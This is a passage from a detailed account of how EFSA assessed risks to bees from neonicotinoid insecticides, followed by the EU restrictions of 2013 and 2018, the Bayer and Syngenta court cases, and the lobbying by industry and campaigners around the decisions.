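For its last review of the three substances, EFSA tried to collect all the relevant evidence. An open call in 2015 brought in 376 contributions from researchers, beekeepers, farmers, companies, campaigners and national authorities. A literature search from 2013 added 546 documents, and an update in June 2016 added another 874. After removing duplicates, the assessors had 1,599. They discarded more than half from their titles and abstracts and read the remaining 680 in full. These contained 968 experiments, of which the assessors appraised 588 in detail, according to EFSA's *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees* (2018), which covers clothianidin.

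The first of the assessment's three stages then used standard assumptions about residues. The second replaced them with residues measured in at least five trials, which for clothianidin in the treated crop were available only for maize and oilseed rape. A computer simulation drew 1,000 combinations of residue, appetite and nectar sugar, and EFSA took the intake that 90% of them did not exceed. This is more realistic than combining the maximum values. For a honeybee forager on winter rape, the estimate was 2.1 nanograms a day at the highest seed dose, compared with 13.65 in the 2013 calculation for rape. The new estimate gave an exposure-to-toxicity ratio of 0.55. In 2013, EFSA would have had no way to interpret that ratio, but the bee guidance set a limit of 0.2, so the use failed.

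The third stage added field and semi-field experiments. EFSA scored each result from 0 (not reliable) to 3 (fully reliable) and ranked the results by how directly they related to the protection goal. For honeybees, colony strength, survival over winter and the death rate of foragers came first. Brood and homing success came second, and behaviour and food stores third. EFSA ignored purely biochemical measurements.

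EFSA's weighing of the evidence produced few firm findings, as the result for honeybees on winter rape at the lower dose shows. Two of the three most relevant measures, colony strength and survival over winter, gave weak evidence of more than negligible harm. The third, forager deaths, had no reliable result. Brood counts gave weak evidence that any harm was negligible, and the other measures were inconclusive. Most of the experiments had scored poorly, often because nobody had measured how much insecticide the bees took in. EFSA concluded that the evidence did not demonstrate a low risk.

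EFSA used that wording, or something close to it, for most uses that reached the third stage, and acknowledged that in most of these cases the data did not indicate a clear high risk either. The main exception was bumblebees on oilseed rape, for which EFSA concluded that clothianidin posed a high risk. This fits what Whitehorn's and Rundlöf's teams had found.

Laboratory studies of learning, memory and other sublethal effects played almost no part. EFSA had dozens of results but left them out because it had no way to convert a bee's poorer memory into a percentage loss of colony strength. Sublethal effects had prompted the review in 2012, but six years later EFSA still had no agreed method for taking most of them into account.

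### One failure was enough

In February 2018, EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* put the findings more simply, stating that most uses posed a risk to wild bees and honeybees and that the overall risk was confirmed. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre took this to mean that the insecticides were very likely harming both. That is a fair reading for bumblebees on oilseed rape, but for honeybees it goes further than the field evidence EFSA had graded.

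EFSA's headline conclusion differs from its detailed results because of how it combined them. It classed a use as high risk if the use posed a high risk to any one group of bees through any one route of exposure. EFSA's *Questions et réponses* (2018) gives the example of imidacloprid on oilseed rape, which posed a low risk to honeybees through nectar and pollen, but a high risk to them through dust and a high risk to bumblebees through nectar and pollen. Every outdoor use of the three substances met the criterion for high risk, but use on maize that stayed in a permanent greenhouse did not.

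The rule makes sense when each failure is a real finding, because clean nectar does not protect a bee from toxic dust. It is harder to defend when a failure only reflects missing data, since an assessor who checks three kinds of bee against several routes of exposure will nearly always find a combination that nobody has studied properly. The clothianidin results, however, did not depend on missing data. For bumblebees on spring rape, EFSA had a measured LD50 of 1.9 nanograms and an estimated intake of at least 5.1 nanograms. The ratio of 2.7 is 74 times the limit in the guidance and would also have exceeded a limit of 1.

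### Could anything pass?

Bayer responded that it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the conclusions, according to Farming News' *Neonicotinoids*. The manufacturers objected more broadly to the guidance, arguing that hardly any product, even one that does bees little harm, could pass the first stage, and that nobody could run the field trial needed to clear those that failed.

EFSA had no toxicity data for solitary bees, so it assumed that they were ten times as sensitive as honeybees and then applied the limit of 0.0054. A solitary bee may therefore take in only about 1/1,850 of the daily dose that kills half of a group of honeybees in ten days, which for clothianidin is 0.0005 nanograms. A bee that drank 100 milligrams of nectar a day would exceed this if the nectar contained more than 0.005 micrograms per kilogram. In one sunflower study, the laboratory could not detect residues below 0.3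 micrograms per kilogram, and EFSA counted an undetected residue as equal to the detection limit, so a clothianidin seed treatment would have failed even if it left no detectable trace in nectar.

Guttation in maize is another example. EFSA assumed that a honeybee drinks 11.4 microlitres of the fluid a day. At the highest measured concentration, this gives an acute ratio of 138. But in a trial of clothianidin granules that EFSA had reviewed in 2013, observers watched maize fields for more than 40 hours and saw only four bees drink.

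No company had ever run a field trial with near the 68 fields per treatment that Woodcock's team had calculated, and it is hard to believe that one would for a single crop.

The case for the guidance is that the alternative was worse. A regulator that clears a substance because a trial with a handful of fields found "no significant effect" is relying on a test that can miss serious losses. The old European scheme worked this way, and the three restricted substances had passed it.

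Each side was right to criticise the other's test, because a trial sensitive enough to detect a 7% loss was impractical and the practical alternative would miss losses that mattered. Someone therefore had to decide who would bear the uncertainty, and the guidance put that burden on the manufacturer.

### The 2023 revision

The Commission and the member states asked EFSA to revise the guidance in 2019, and EFSA published the new version on 11 May 2023, according to its *Risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023). This time the Commission and the member states, rather than EFSA, chose the limit, which was a 10% reduction in the size of honeybee colonies. The law forbids unacceptable effects without quantifying them, and *Bees and pesticides* explains that defining an unacceptable effect is outside EFSA's remit as a risk assessor.

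The change from 7% to 10% halves the number of fields a trial needs. With the 15% variation between fields used earlier as an illustration, that number falls from 72 per treatment to about 35, which is still far more than any of the published trials had.

EFSA reports that a majority of member states preferred to leave the limit for bumblebees and solitary bees undefined until there are better data. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but it means there is no numerical limit for the bees with the strongest field evidence of harm. The states also decided to require field and semi-field studies more often, which should eventually supply some of the missing data.

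### Other assessors, same evidence

In March 2013, two months after EFSA's conclusions, Britain's Defra published its own assessment. Defra could not rule out rare effects on bees in the field, but concluded that they did not occur under normal circumstances and that the risk to bee populations was low. It had little new evidence apart from the Fera bumblebee trial, which EFSA soon rejected.

Defra and EFSA disagreed mainly about what a lack of good field evidence meant. Defra was reassured to find no proof of harm outside the laboratory, but EFSA was looking for proof of safety and recorded its absence as a data gap. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee reviewed much the same material that spring, disagreed with the government and called for a moratorium. By November 2017 the government had changed its mind, on the advice of its expert committee on pesticides.

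In 2014, Charles Godfray of the University of Oxford and his colleagues published *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning neonicotinoid insecticides and insect pollinators*, which summarised the science without recommending a policy. It listed the findings as short statements, each labelled by the strength of its support. The evidence that neonicotinoids can harm individual bees was strong, but the evidence about populations in the field was much thinner. Their 2015 update added the Swedish trial and other new work, which strengthened the case for harm to wild bees. They still found little evidence of how pollinator populations would respond to the insecticides or to a ban, so a minister could have cited either summary for or against the restrictions.

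The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a different conclusion from a different test. Its preliminary assessment of imidacloprid, in January 2016, relied on an experiment in which researchers fed honeybee colonies sugar solution containing various concentrations of the insecticide. The EPA concluded that harm to colonies was likely above 25 micrograms per kilogram of nectar and unlikely below that level. Nectar from citrus and cotton could exceed it, but maize was not a concern on this measure because it produces no nectar. The assessment suggested limits on particular crops and sprays, but gave no general grounds for restricting treated seed.

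Much of the difference comes from the choice of bee. The EPA used honeybee colonies to represent other bees, but honeybee colonies can absorb heavy losses. In Whitehorn's earlier study, bumblebees raised far fewer queens on sugar water with about 1/36 of the EPA's threshold concentration, although they also ate contaminated pollen. An agency that protects honeybee colonies can reasonably accept residues that would be too high under a 7% limit for bumblebees.

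### Acetamiprid: lower risk to bees, new doubts about people

Acetamiprid is also a neonicotinoid, but honeybees tolerate far more of it, largely because they can break it down quickly. Its oral LD50 is about 14.5 micrograms per bee, nearly 4,000 times that of clothianidin. In its 2012 statement, EFSA considered the results of Henry's and Whitehorn's experiments unlikely to apply to acetamiprid. In 2018, the EU renewed its approval until 28 February 2033.

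France objected and submitted new studies. EFSA's pesticide panel reviewed them in November 2021 and, according to *Statement on the testing strategy and timelines*, found no conclusive evidence that acetamiprid was more hazardous to people, bees, birds, aquatic life or soil organisms than the earlier assessment had found. But it recommended checking whether the substance disrupts hormones. In July 2022 the Commission asked EFSA to reassess acetamiprid's toxicity to humans.

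The concern was developmental neurotoxicity, meaning harm to the developing brain before birth or in early childhood. Neonicotinoids act on a type of receptor that helps guide brain growth in humans. The EU's acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk, was already based on a study of this effect in rats. *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 50th Session* gives the intake as 0.025 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, after division by a safety factor of 100, so the reference dose in rats was 2.5 milligrams per kilogram. In 2011, a joint panel of two United Nations agencies had set a limit of 0.07 milligrams per kilogram, almost three times as high as the EU's.

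Hernandez‐Jerez, Coja and colleagues (2024), in *Statement on the toxicological properties and maximum residue levels of acetamiprid*, reported EFSA's new assessment. They found major uncertainties in the evidence on brain development and proposed an additional safety factor of five:

2.5 ÷ (100 × 5) = 0.005 milligrams per kilogram per day

For an adult weighing 70 kilograms, the acceptable intake falls from 1.75 milligrams a day to 0.35. EFSA lowered the limit because the existing studies could not show that the old one was safe for the developing brain. It had not found that people were being harmed at the old limit.

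This is a less restrictive way to handle missing data than the one EFSA used for bees. A toxicologist can divide a safe dose by five and leave the product on the market, provided that residues in food stay low enough. The bee assessors could not do this for clothianidin on oilseed rape, because the residue in nectar depends on the seed dose, which has to be high enough to kill pests. In September 2025 EFSA set out which further tests acetamiprid needs for effects on brain development and hormones, and how long they should take.

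## The votes, the regulations and the court rulings

In January 2013, EFSA identified some high risks and a long list of data gaps. The Commission and the member states then had to decide whether these findings justified banning three widely used insecticides on most crops. The Commission thought they did, the states could not agree, and Bayer and Syngenta asked the EU courts to overturn the resulting restrictions. In their 2018 and 2021 judgments, the courts set out how strong the evidence of harm must be before a restriction is lawful.

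### 2013: restrictions without a qualified majority

The Commission put its draft to a standing committee of the member states in mid-March 2013. The committee reached no qualified majority for or against it, so the text went to the appeal committee, which voted on 29 April. Fifteen of the 27 states supported the restrictions, eight opposed them and four abstained. A qualified majority then required 255 of 345 votes, and larger countries had more votes. Abstentions made a majority in favour as hard to reach as votes against did. After this second deadlock, the Commission could adopt the text on its own authority, which it did on 24 May.

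The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 485/2013* (2013) banned:

- all use by amateurs, indoors and outdoors
- seed and soil treatment of cereals sown from January to June, and spraying of cereals at any time
- seed treatment, soil treatment and spraying of around 100 crops that attract bees, including oilseed rape, maize, sunflower and soya, except in greenhouses and except for sprays after flowering
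- the sale and sowing of treated seed of the restricted crops, except in greenhouses, from 1 December 2013

Farmers could still sow treated winter cereals. They could also sow treated sugar beet, because the Commission did not count crops harvested before flowering as attractive to bees.

The manufacturers had until 31 December 2014 to supply more data. For clothianidin, the Commission wanted information on seven subjects: pollinators other than honeybees, residues in succeeding crops, uptake by flowering weeds, honeydew (the sugary liquid that aphids excrete), guttation, dust, and the effects of contaminated nectar and pollen on honeybee colonies. These covered most of what scientists disputed, so the Commission restricted the substances first and asked for much of the evidence afterwards. It let researchers keep sowing treated seed in experiments, because otherwise nobody could have run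 new field trials in the EU.

The Commission also promised to start reviewing the new scientific information within two years. *The Science, Law and Policy of Neonicotinoids and Bees* (Alemanno, 2013) called the measure a temporary ban, but the restrictions had no expiry date and would have stayed in force if the review had never reached a conclusion.

### 2018: the ban on all outdoor use

The review led to wider restrictions. EFSA found in February 2018 that every outdoor use posed a high risk to at least one group of bees. On 27 April the member states approved a ban on all outdoor uses, this time by a qualified majority. The European Commission (2018) adopted the new rules on 29 May, and they took effect on 19 June. National authorities had until 19 September to withdraw or amend their authorisations, and the last grace periods ended on 19 December.

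| Use of the three restricted substances | After the 2013 restrictions | After the 2018 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Treated seed of rape, maize and sunflower | Banned outdoors | Banned outdoors |
| Treated seed of winter cereals and sugar beet | Allowed | Banned outdoors |
| Spraying of bee-attractive crops after flowering | Allowed | Banned outdoors |
| Greenhouse crops | Allowed | Allowed only if the crop stays in a permanent greenhouse |

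Bayer did not challenge the 2018 regulations, although they were stricter than the 2013 restrictions it was already fighting in court. The litigation therefore concerned only the earlier restrictions and the evidence available in 2013.

### What the judges could review

The General Court dismissed the suits by Bayer and Syngenta on 17 May 2018, three weeks after the vote on the outdoor ban. Syngenta did not appeal, so Bayer's appeal covered only clothianidin and imidacloprid. The new rules had replaced the old restrictions by then, but a win could still have helped Bayer claim damages. Syngenta had asked for at least €367.9 million in its own suit. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal on 6 May 2021.

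Neither court decided whether neonicotinoids were harming bee colonies. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union said that the Commission has broad discretion in such technical matters. The court checked whether the Commission had followed the procedure, stated the facts accurately and avoided a "manifest error of assessment". To prove a manifest error, a company must produce enough evidence to make the Commission's view of the facts implausible, so evidence that supports a different view equally well is not sufficient.

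Syngenta, for example, cited the British assessment by Defra, which had judged the risk low. The General Court answered that Defra had merely drawn different conclusions from facts that EFSA had already considered, and that the Commission was free to draw its own.

### What counts as new knowledge

The companies argued first that the Commission should not have opened a review, because the 2012 experiments by Henry, Whitehorn and Schneider contained nothing new. The General Court agreed that a review required new knowledge, and that repetition, unfounded suppositions and political considerations did not count. But it compared the experiments with what regulators had known at the last official assessment, rather than with what scientists knew the day before publication. Otherwise, small advances could add up to a serious concern without any one of them being new enough to justify a review.

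This undermined a study that Bayer had commissioned to show that the results were not new. The study compared the findings of Henry and Schneider with 35 other studies, 21 of which had appeared after the official assessments of the substances. Its acknowledgement that microchips measured the effects on individual foragers more precisely than earlier methods also helped the Commission. The court held that confirming an old result with a more reliable method also produces new knowledge, because it makes the result more certain.

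In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the General Court had set too strict a condition for opening a review. The regulation lets the Commission review an approval "at any time", so it can open a review on its own initiative without new scientific or technical knowledge, though it needs such knowledge to restrict or withdraw the approval. The error did not change the outcome, but the ruling means that a company can no longer stop a review at the start by attacking the studies that prompted it.

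Bayer also complained that the General Court had ruled for the Commission merely because the law on bees had become stricter. The Court of Justice rejected this reading of the ruling. A stricter law changes the test a substance must pass, but the Commission still needs new data that invalidate the earlier conclusion that the substance was acceptable.

### How complete the assessment must be

EFSA had about eight months for its assessment, from April to December 2012. The companies called this too short and wanted the Commission to wait until EFSA had finished its bee guidance. The General Court conceded that a later deadline would probably have allowed a more complete and accurate assessment, and that the early one might leave EFSA unable to rule out risks that did not exist. But waiting would have delayed protection if the risks were real, and the court let the Commission choose between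 speed and completeness.

The Court of Justice agreed. It held that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment under the precautionary principle, because the principle applies when the science is uncertain. The Commission does not have to wait for studies already under way, even if they might call the existing data into question. It also does not have to give the manufacturer time to run new studies to fill the gaps. Bayer had the right to comment on the evidence during the review, and had done so several times.

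This is a hard rule for manufacturers. EFSA identified many of the gaps only in its final conclusions, and a field trial takes at least a season, so the companies could not have filled those gaps before the Commission acted. In this case, however, waiting would probably not have kept the products on the market for long. EFSA's 2018 review drew on five more years of research, and its conclusions led to a wider ban.

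The companies also objected to EFSA's choice of guidance. The European test scheme, updated in 2010, was still the official one, and Bayer argued that EFSA had to follow it. EFSA had instead drawn on its own scientific opinion of May 2012, which criticised the scheme for neglecting some of the ways bees encounter pesticides. The Court of Justice found nothing wrong with this. The duty to use existing guidance documents applies when a company seeks approval for a substance, but in a review the Commission may rely on any new scientific or technical knowledge, whatever document it comes from.

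The campaign group PAN Europe (2021) welcomed this as permission to use EFSA's latest findings before the member states endorse them, a step it said could take 10 to 15 years. The judgment is worded broadly enough to support that reading for scientific findings. But EFSA had used its opinion mainly to identify weaknesses in the old tests, and the judges did not decide whether EFSA can apply a numerical limit, such as the 7% in the bee guidance, without the states' agreement.

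### Who must prove what

In a review, the Commission bears the initial burden of proof. According to the Court of Justice, once the Commission has raised reasonable doubt, the burden returns to the manufacturer, which must show that its substance meets the approval criteria. Bayer argued that a substance regulators had already assessed and approved deserved more protection than a new one, but the court refused to set a higher standard of proof for restricting approved substances.

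Bayer's best argument was about inferring risk to colonies from harm to individual bees. The legal criterion protects the survival and development of honeybee colonies, but much of EFSA's evidence concerned doses that kill single bees. The General Court noted that both sides accepted a correlation between the risk to individual bees and the risk to colonies. Nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before the effects became unacceptable, and the court held that the Commission could act without waiting for scientists to find out.

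The scientific dispute over whether colonies make up for lost foragers therefore did little to help the companies. While it was unresolved, the Commission could cite the risk to individual bees, and the companies had to show that colonies would be safe. They had no field trial good enough to show this, so EFSA's pessimistic estimates were legally sufficient.

The companies also relied on monitoring data from several countries, which they said showed no link between the insecticides and colony losses. Bayer argued that although a correlation does not prove a cause, the absence of any correlation proves that there is no cause. The court disagreed, because monitoring programmes usually have no unexposed control group and do not control how much insecticide the bees encounter. The judges thought such programmes could show only that two facts coincide, and they reserved the word "correlation"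 for cases where someone has established a link between the two.

Statisticians use "correlated" differently, to mean that two things tend to vary together, and observational data such as the English wild bee records can reveal such patterns. But the judges were right to reject Bayer's inference, since mites or bad weather can mask a real effect, and the German monitoring project had too few colonies with known exposure to detect one. The court concluded that the monitoring data could cast doubt on the concerns about bees but could not show that they were unfounded.

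### Uses that EFSA had not assessed

The Commission also banned sprays on bee-attractive crops in 2013, although EFSA had by then assessed only seed treatments and granules. Bayer said this ban was based on a hypothetical risk. The General Court ruled that the Commission could restrict uses EFSA had not assessed if it could reasonably assume that they posed similar risks to the assessed uses.

The Commission gave two reasons for this assumption. The first was that the insecticide moves down the plant from the sprayed leaves. Both sides cited studies on this point, but the court found none of them strong enough to justify the ban. The second was that some of the spray lands on the soil, where the roots can absorb it and the plant can carry it up into its flowers, much as happens with a seed treatment. The court accepted this argument, and the Court of Justice upheld its reasoning. EFSA's 2015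 assessment of the sprays also supported the assumption.

The evidence for banning amateur use was weaker. The Commission feared that amateurs would ignore the instructions, but neither side had shown how often this happened. Bayer cited a survey that it said showed about 80% of respondents read pesticide labels always or most of the time. The judges checked the copy Bayer had submitted and found that the figure was 66%, while the other 34% read them only sometimes or never. The court considered the survey sufficient evidence, given how toxic the substances were, although it did not measure how often anyone endangered bees.

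The ban even covered indoor use, which the court acknowledged was unlikely to endanger bees if people followed the instructions. It upheld the ban because some people might be tempted to use such an effective insecticide in the garden. The Court of Justice added that the authorities may consider how feasible it is to check compliance when deciding how much risk to accept, and nobody inspects amateur gardeners. This part of the ruling depends much more on the judges' deference to the Commission than on data about bees.

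### The duty to weigh the costs

On the same day, the General Court of the European Union ruled on another insecticide, BASF's fipronil. Fipronil is not a neonicotinoid, but the Commission had restricted it in August 2013 under the same review procedure. The restrictions allowed its use only on greenhouse crops and on the seed of leeks, onions, shallots and brassica vegetables that farmers harvest before flowering. The court annulled the restrictions because, regardless of the evidence about bees, the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by not first comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing.

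The ban on selling and sowing other fipronil-treated seed remained in force. BASF had no legal right to challenge that part because it did not sell treated seed. According to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, BASF's partial win changed nothing for farmers because the company had decided not to renew its registration for seed treatment.

The Commission had made a very brief comparison for the three neonicotinoids. On 21 January 2013, five days after EFSA published its conclusions, officials sent the responsible commissioner a note. An annex summarised a study, funded by Bayer and Syngenta, of what a ban would cost. Alemanno reports the study's estimate that neonicotinoid seed treatments added more than €2 billion a year to crop revenues and cut production costs by nearly €1 billion. The annex also mentioned that campaigners wanted a total ban and that the Commission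 lacked a complete overview of the alternative products.

Bayer dismissed this as a four-bullet-point summary of an industry study, but the General Court found it sufficient. The Commission had to have "acquainted itself with the effects" of acting and of not acting, and to have taken them into account. It did not have to write a formal report or calculate the costs precisely, since precise figures are usually impossible when the risk is uncertain. The manufacturers' study thus helped the Commission meet a duty that it had failed to meet for fipronil.

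The court also relied on the experience of countries that had already suspended some uses. None had reported damage to farm output or the environment, and the judges let the Commission infer that any damage was insignificant. One of the companies objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The objection is fair, and the court used similar reasoning when it declined to accept the companies' monitoring programmes, which had found no harm to bees, as proof of safety. The precautionary principle gives some justification for treating the two differently, because it puts the environment ahead of economic interests. That is a reason to give costs less weight, but a lack of reports is still not good evidence that the costs are small.

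The duty may be weaker than BASF's victory suggests. On Bayer's appeal, the Court of Justice said that the only assessment the pesticide rules prescribe is that of the risks to bees. It then found the Commission's comparison adequate "even assuming" that the Commission had a separate duty to make one, which leaves open whether the review procedure requires it. The Commission must still keep its measures proportionate and choose the least restrictive one that achieves its aim.

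### Lawyers' objections

In 2013, Alemanno doubted that the restrictions met the legal conditions for invoking the precautionary principle. The Commission had not expressly relied on the principle in the regulation, but he considered the restrictions clearly based on it. The courts later disagreed with him about the three neonicotinoids. The fipronil judgment shows that a restriction can still fail to meet the conditions, at least when the Commission skips a required step.

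Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, saw little new in the General Court's account of the precautionary principle but criticised how the court applied it. They argued that the deadline for EFSA's work blurred the line between scientific assessment and political choice, because the Commission's choice of deadline determined which evidence EFSA could consider and which risks it could rule out. Leone (2022), in *Pesticides in Court*, similarly argues that regulatory science depends on value judgements, which the authorities should make visible.

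Their point about the deadline is persuasive, and the General Court came close to conceding it when it described the choice between speed and completeness. A finding that EFSA "could not exclude" a risk partly reflects how much time the Commission gave it to investigate. That does not make the decision unlawful, because someone has to set a deadline and a long one also favours one side.

Bozzini and Stokes noted that the Commission had since adopted a stricter policy on assessing costs. Its 2017 guidelines call for a proportionate impact assessment with every decision that invokes the precautionary principle. A four-point summary of an industry study would be hard to defend under that policy, but the General Court judged the 2013 decision by the looser guidelines of 2000.

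They also questioned how EFSA had selected its evidence. For the 2013 conclusions, EFSA had considered some published papers but had apparently not done the systematic literature search that its own guidelines recommend for new applications. The General Court held that the rules on reviews do not require a systematic search, but that an assessment must use the best available data. Bozzini and Stokes thought this left the standard too vague, especially where the science is disputed. EFSA did search systematically for its 2018 review, but the judgment would not have obliged it to.

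## Lobbying by manufacturers, farmers, beekeepers and campaigners

Bayer and Syngenta began lobbying against the restrictions about a year before they went to court, and campaigners lobbied just as hard in favour. Many of the manufacturers' letters are public because Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained them under EU rules on access to documents. The British government released others. The letters are good evidence of what the companies wanted and how they argued for it, but they seldom show whether officials acted differently as a result.

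### Letters to Brussels

In June 2012, France announced that it would withdraw Syngenta's thiamethoxam treatment for oilseed rape. Syngenta urged the EU health commissioner, John Dalli, to resist pressure from "a small group of activists and hobby beekeepers", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Pesticides against pollinators*. The company's chief executive, Michael Mack, also wrote to Dalli, mentioning his lunch with Barack Obama and other leaders at the G8 summit two weeks earlier. Bayer blamed past bee poisonings on careless use of its products. That explanation does not fit the worst German case, in which bees were poisoned by dust from badly coated seed that farmers had bought in good faith.

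In November, Syngenta wrote to two more commissioners and every EU agriculture minister, warning against "wrong conclusions from a rushed process". The complaint served Syngenta's interests, but it had some merit. The General Court later conceded that a longer deadline would probably have produced a better assessment.

### The dispute over EFSA's press release

Syngenta saw EFSA's press release in January 2013 before EFSA published it. The company wrote that the text was wrong in a major respect and went beyond EFSA's mandate. Syngenta gave EFSA until 11 o'clock to confirm that the text would be corrected, and said it would otherwise consider its legal options. EFSA published the release without major changes.

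Syngenta then asked for every draft, the internal correspondence and handwritten meeting notes. It accused EFSA's director of personally overruling her staff's proposal to correct the text, and said it was considering "the identity of specific defendants in any possible court action". The Guardian's *Insecticide firms in secret bid to stop ban that could save bees* (2013) called this a threat to sue individual officials. The letter stopped just short of making that threat, but an official who received it would have had good reason to worry.

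Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify the disputed passage. It may be EFSA's statement that only uses on crops unattractive to honeybees "were considered acceptable". If so, Syngenta had a point about the mandate, because the Commission and the member states decide which risks are acceptable.

In February, Syngenta asked the Commission to withdraw its proposal. It argued in *EFSA review of risk to bees from neonicotinoid technology is fundamentally flawed* (2013) that EFSA had assumed sowing rates two to four times higher than modern farmers use. But EFSA had to assess the uses that governments had authorised, which can involve higher rates than farmers normally use. Even at lower rates, the products might still have failed the assessment. Dividing EFSA's ratio of 3.6 for clothianidin on oilseed rape by four gives 0.9, still well above the limit of 0.2 that EFSA adopted that July.

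One of the sowing rates was indeed wrong. EFSA revised its assessment of treated sunflower seed in Greece after the Greek authority reported that it had submitted too high a figure, and Syngenta confirmed that it had given the authority inaccurate data. EFSA replaced its finding of "risk identified" for acute risk from dust with a statement that it could not complete the assessment, but its overall conclusions stayed the same.

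Bayer hired Exponent, an American consultancy, to review EFSA's conclusions. Exponent's panel objected that EFSA had used unrealistic exposures and unfairly discounted field studies. Corporate Europe Observatory dismissed the review because Exponent specialises in defending products against regulation. That is a reason to check the review closely, but the objection about exposures has some merit, because EFSA's first estimates combined several worst-case assumptions. The objection about field studies is weaker, because most of those studies had serious flaws.

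### The €17 billion forecast

In one letter, Syngenta put the cost of losing neonicotinoids at up to €1 billion. In its November letter, the company gave a figure of more than €17 billion over five years, which it attributed to "independent analysis". The source appears to have been a study by the Humboldt Forum for Food and Agriculture, a think tank whose supporters included Bayer. The forum published the study in mid-January 2013, just before EFSA released its conclusions.

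The study covered six crops in ten countries. The manufacturers' association ECPA promoted it in *Report Confirms Essential Value of Neonicotinoid Pesticides for Europe* (2013), citing possible losses of €4.5 billion, at least 50,000 farm jobs and up to €17 billion over five years. ECPA called the study independent, but disclosed in the release's notes to editors that Bayer and Syngenta had financed it and that the European farmers' lobby Copa-Cogeca, the seed industry and ECPA itself had supported it. But Corporate Europe Observatory found no mention of the funding in the companies' letters to officials.

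Campaigners attacked the forecast at once. In *PAN-Europe opinion on the Humboldt report* (2013), the Pesticide Action Network complained that the study ignored existing national bans, assumed farmers would replace neonicotinoids only with other chemicals, and relied on data nobody else could check. These are serious objections, because crop rotation can control some maize pests without insecticide. Greenpeace also attacked the study in *Corporate science fiction* (2013).

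The network's figures were not much better. It pointed out that Italian maize yields were the same in 2011 as in 2008, the year Italy suspended the seed treatments. But yields had fallen by 12% in 2009. National averages cannot separate the effect of a ban from that of the weather. The network also compared a loss of €3.4 billion a year with the €15 billion that insect pollination is worth to the EU. This comparison makes sense only if neonicotinoids threatened all insect pollination, which nobody had shown. Harvest records from after the restrictions are a better test than either side's forecast.

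British farmers' leaders also used the study. South West Farmer reported the NFU's warning that losing the seed treatments would cost Britain about £630 million a year and could cut winter wheat yields by up to 20% in bad years such as 2012. The farming press often left out the qualification about bad years. McGrath reports in *Politics meets Science* that Lynn Dicks, a pollinator scientist at Cambridge, called the resulting headline a "disingenuous interpretation". The wheat figure also became largely irrelevant, because the 2013 restrictions still let farmers sow treated winter cereals.

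The forecast is one of the few lobbying documents with a traceable effect on the official record. It was meant to prevent the restrictions, but it helped defend them because the Commission could cite it in court as evidence of having considered the costs.

### An action plan instead of a ban

On 28 March 2013, between the two votes, Syngenta (2013) and Bayer proposed an action plan for bee health. They offered to support more flowering field margins, a monitoring programme that would test for neonicotinoids, mandatory safety rules for treated seed, cleaner sowing machines, and research on parasites and viruses. Syngenta's chief operating officer, John Atkin, said that a ban "would not save a single hive".

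The measures against dust were the most useful part of the plan. Dust from maize drills had killed bees in Germany, and Bayer reported that a prototype air cleaner removed well over 95% of such dust. The plan did much less about contaminated nectar and pollen, the main concern on oilseed rape. The companies also wanted to sow the flower margins alongside treated crops, where wildflowers can take up the insecticide. The extra food might still have helped bees overall, but the companies would have had to test that.

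The plan included no budget and no target for the area of flowers. The Commission went ahead with its proposal a month later, and no released document shows that the offer changed any government's vote.

### What the British documents show

Britain abstained in the first vote, on 15 March 2013. Four days later, a special adviser to Owen Paterson, the environment secretary, met a representative of Syngenta. Nobody took minutes, according to Defra's *Request for Information* (2013), and two phone calls and two emails followed in April. Shortly before the second vote, Paterson wrote to Syngenta that he was "extremely disappointed" by the Commission's proposal and that British efforts against it would "intensify in the coming days". Britain then voted against the restrictions.

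Syngenta's lobbying may have hardened the government's position, but it did not create it. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Pollinators and Pesticides* (2013) records that Defra had already concluded in September 2012 that the new bee studies did not justify changing the rules. Paterson had also asked the new health commissioner, Tonio Borg, in February not to rush (FarmingUK's *Neonicitinoids decision must not be rushed*). The documents show a minister and a company working towards the same result.

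Campaigners also had access. Defra listed four meetings with campaign groups between October 2012 and April 2013, including one where a minister and the chief scientific adviser met several groups together. It held 19 documents from its dealings with these groups, and listed 37 for manufacturers, the NFU and the British Beekeepers Association, of which 15 concerned Syngenta and 13 the NFU. These counts include the ministry's own replies and briefings, so they are a poor measure of influence. They also exclude contacts elsewhere in government. One of the 37 documents is a briefing for the science minister's own meeting with Syngenta.

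Both sides threatened the British government with legal action. The insect charity Buglife prepared a claim for judicial review in the winter of 2012–13, and Bayer's lawyers sent a formal warning the following summer, even though Britain had voted the way Bayer wanted.

### Petitions and beekeepers

The online campaign group Avaaz collected 2.6 million signatures for a ban. Paterson received 80,000 emails and called them a "cyber-attack". On 26 April 2013, the fashion designers Vivienne Westwood and Katharine Hamnett led a march of about 400 people to Downing Street, where they delivered the petition and a poll in which 71% of British respondents supported a ban. Britain voted against the restrictions three days later.

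The petition asked people to "save bees from extinction", which Dicks called absurd. Honeybees were not close to extinction, and the evidence showed declines in some wild bee species, with several probable causes. Campaigners had good evidence that neonicotinoids could harm bees but exaggerated it, much as the manufacturers exaggerated the cost of a ban. Dicks found the misinformation on both sides frustrating but thought it a necessary part of getting politicians to act quickly.

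Beekeepers were divided. French beekeepers' unions had opposed neonicotinoid seed treatments since the 1990s. French, German and Austrian beekeeping organisations joined Bayer's lawsuit on the Commission's side, while the NFU and seed producers joined on Bayer's side. The British Beekeepers Association was more cautious. Until about 2010 it had taken money from Bayer, Syngenta and other companies in return for endorsing some of their insecticides as safe for bees, which angered many of its members.

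### Charges against the scientists

In December 2014, The Times reported on a note of a 2010 meeting in Switzerland where a few scientists discussed how to get neonicotinoids banned. They wanted to place a paper by carefully chosen authors in a leading journal so that environmental groups could build a campaign on it. Scientists from this circle helped found the Task Force on Systemic Pesticides, which later published the Worldwide Integrated Assessment, a review of hundreds of studies.

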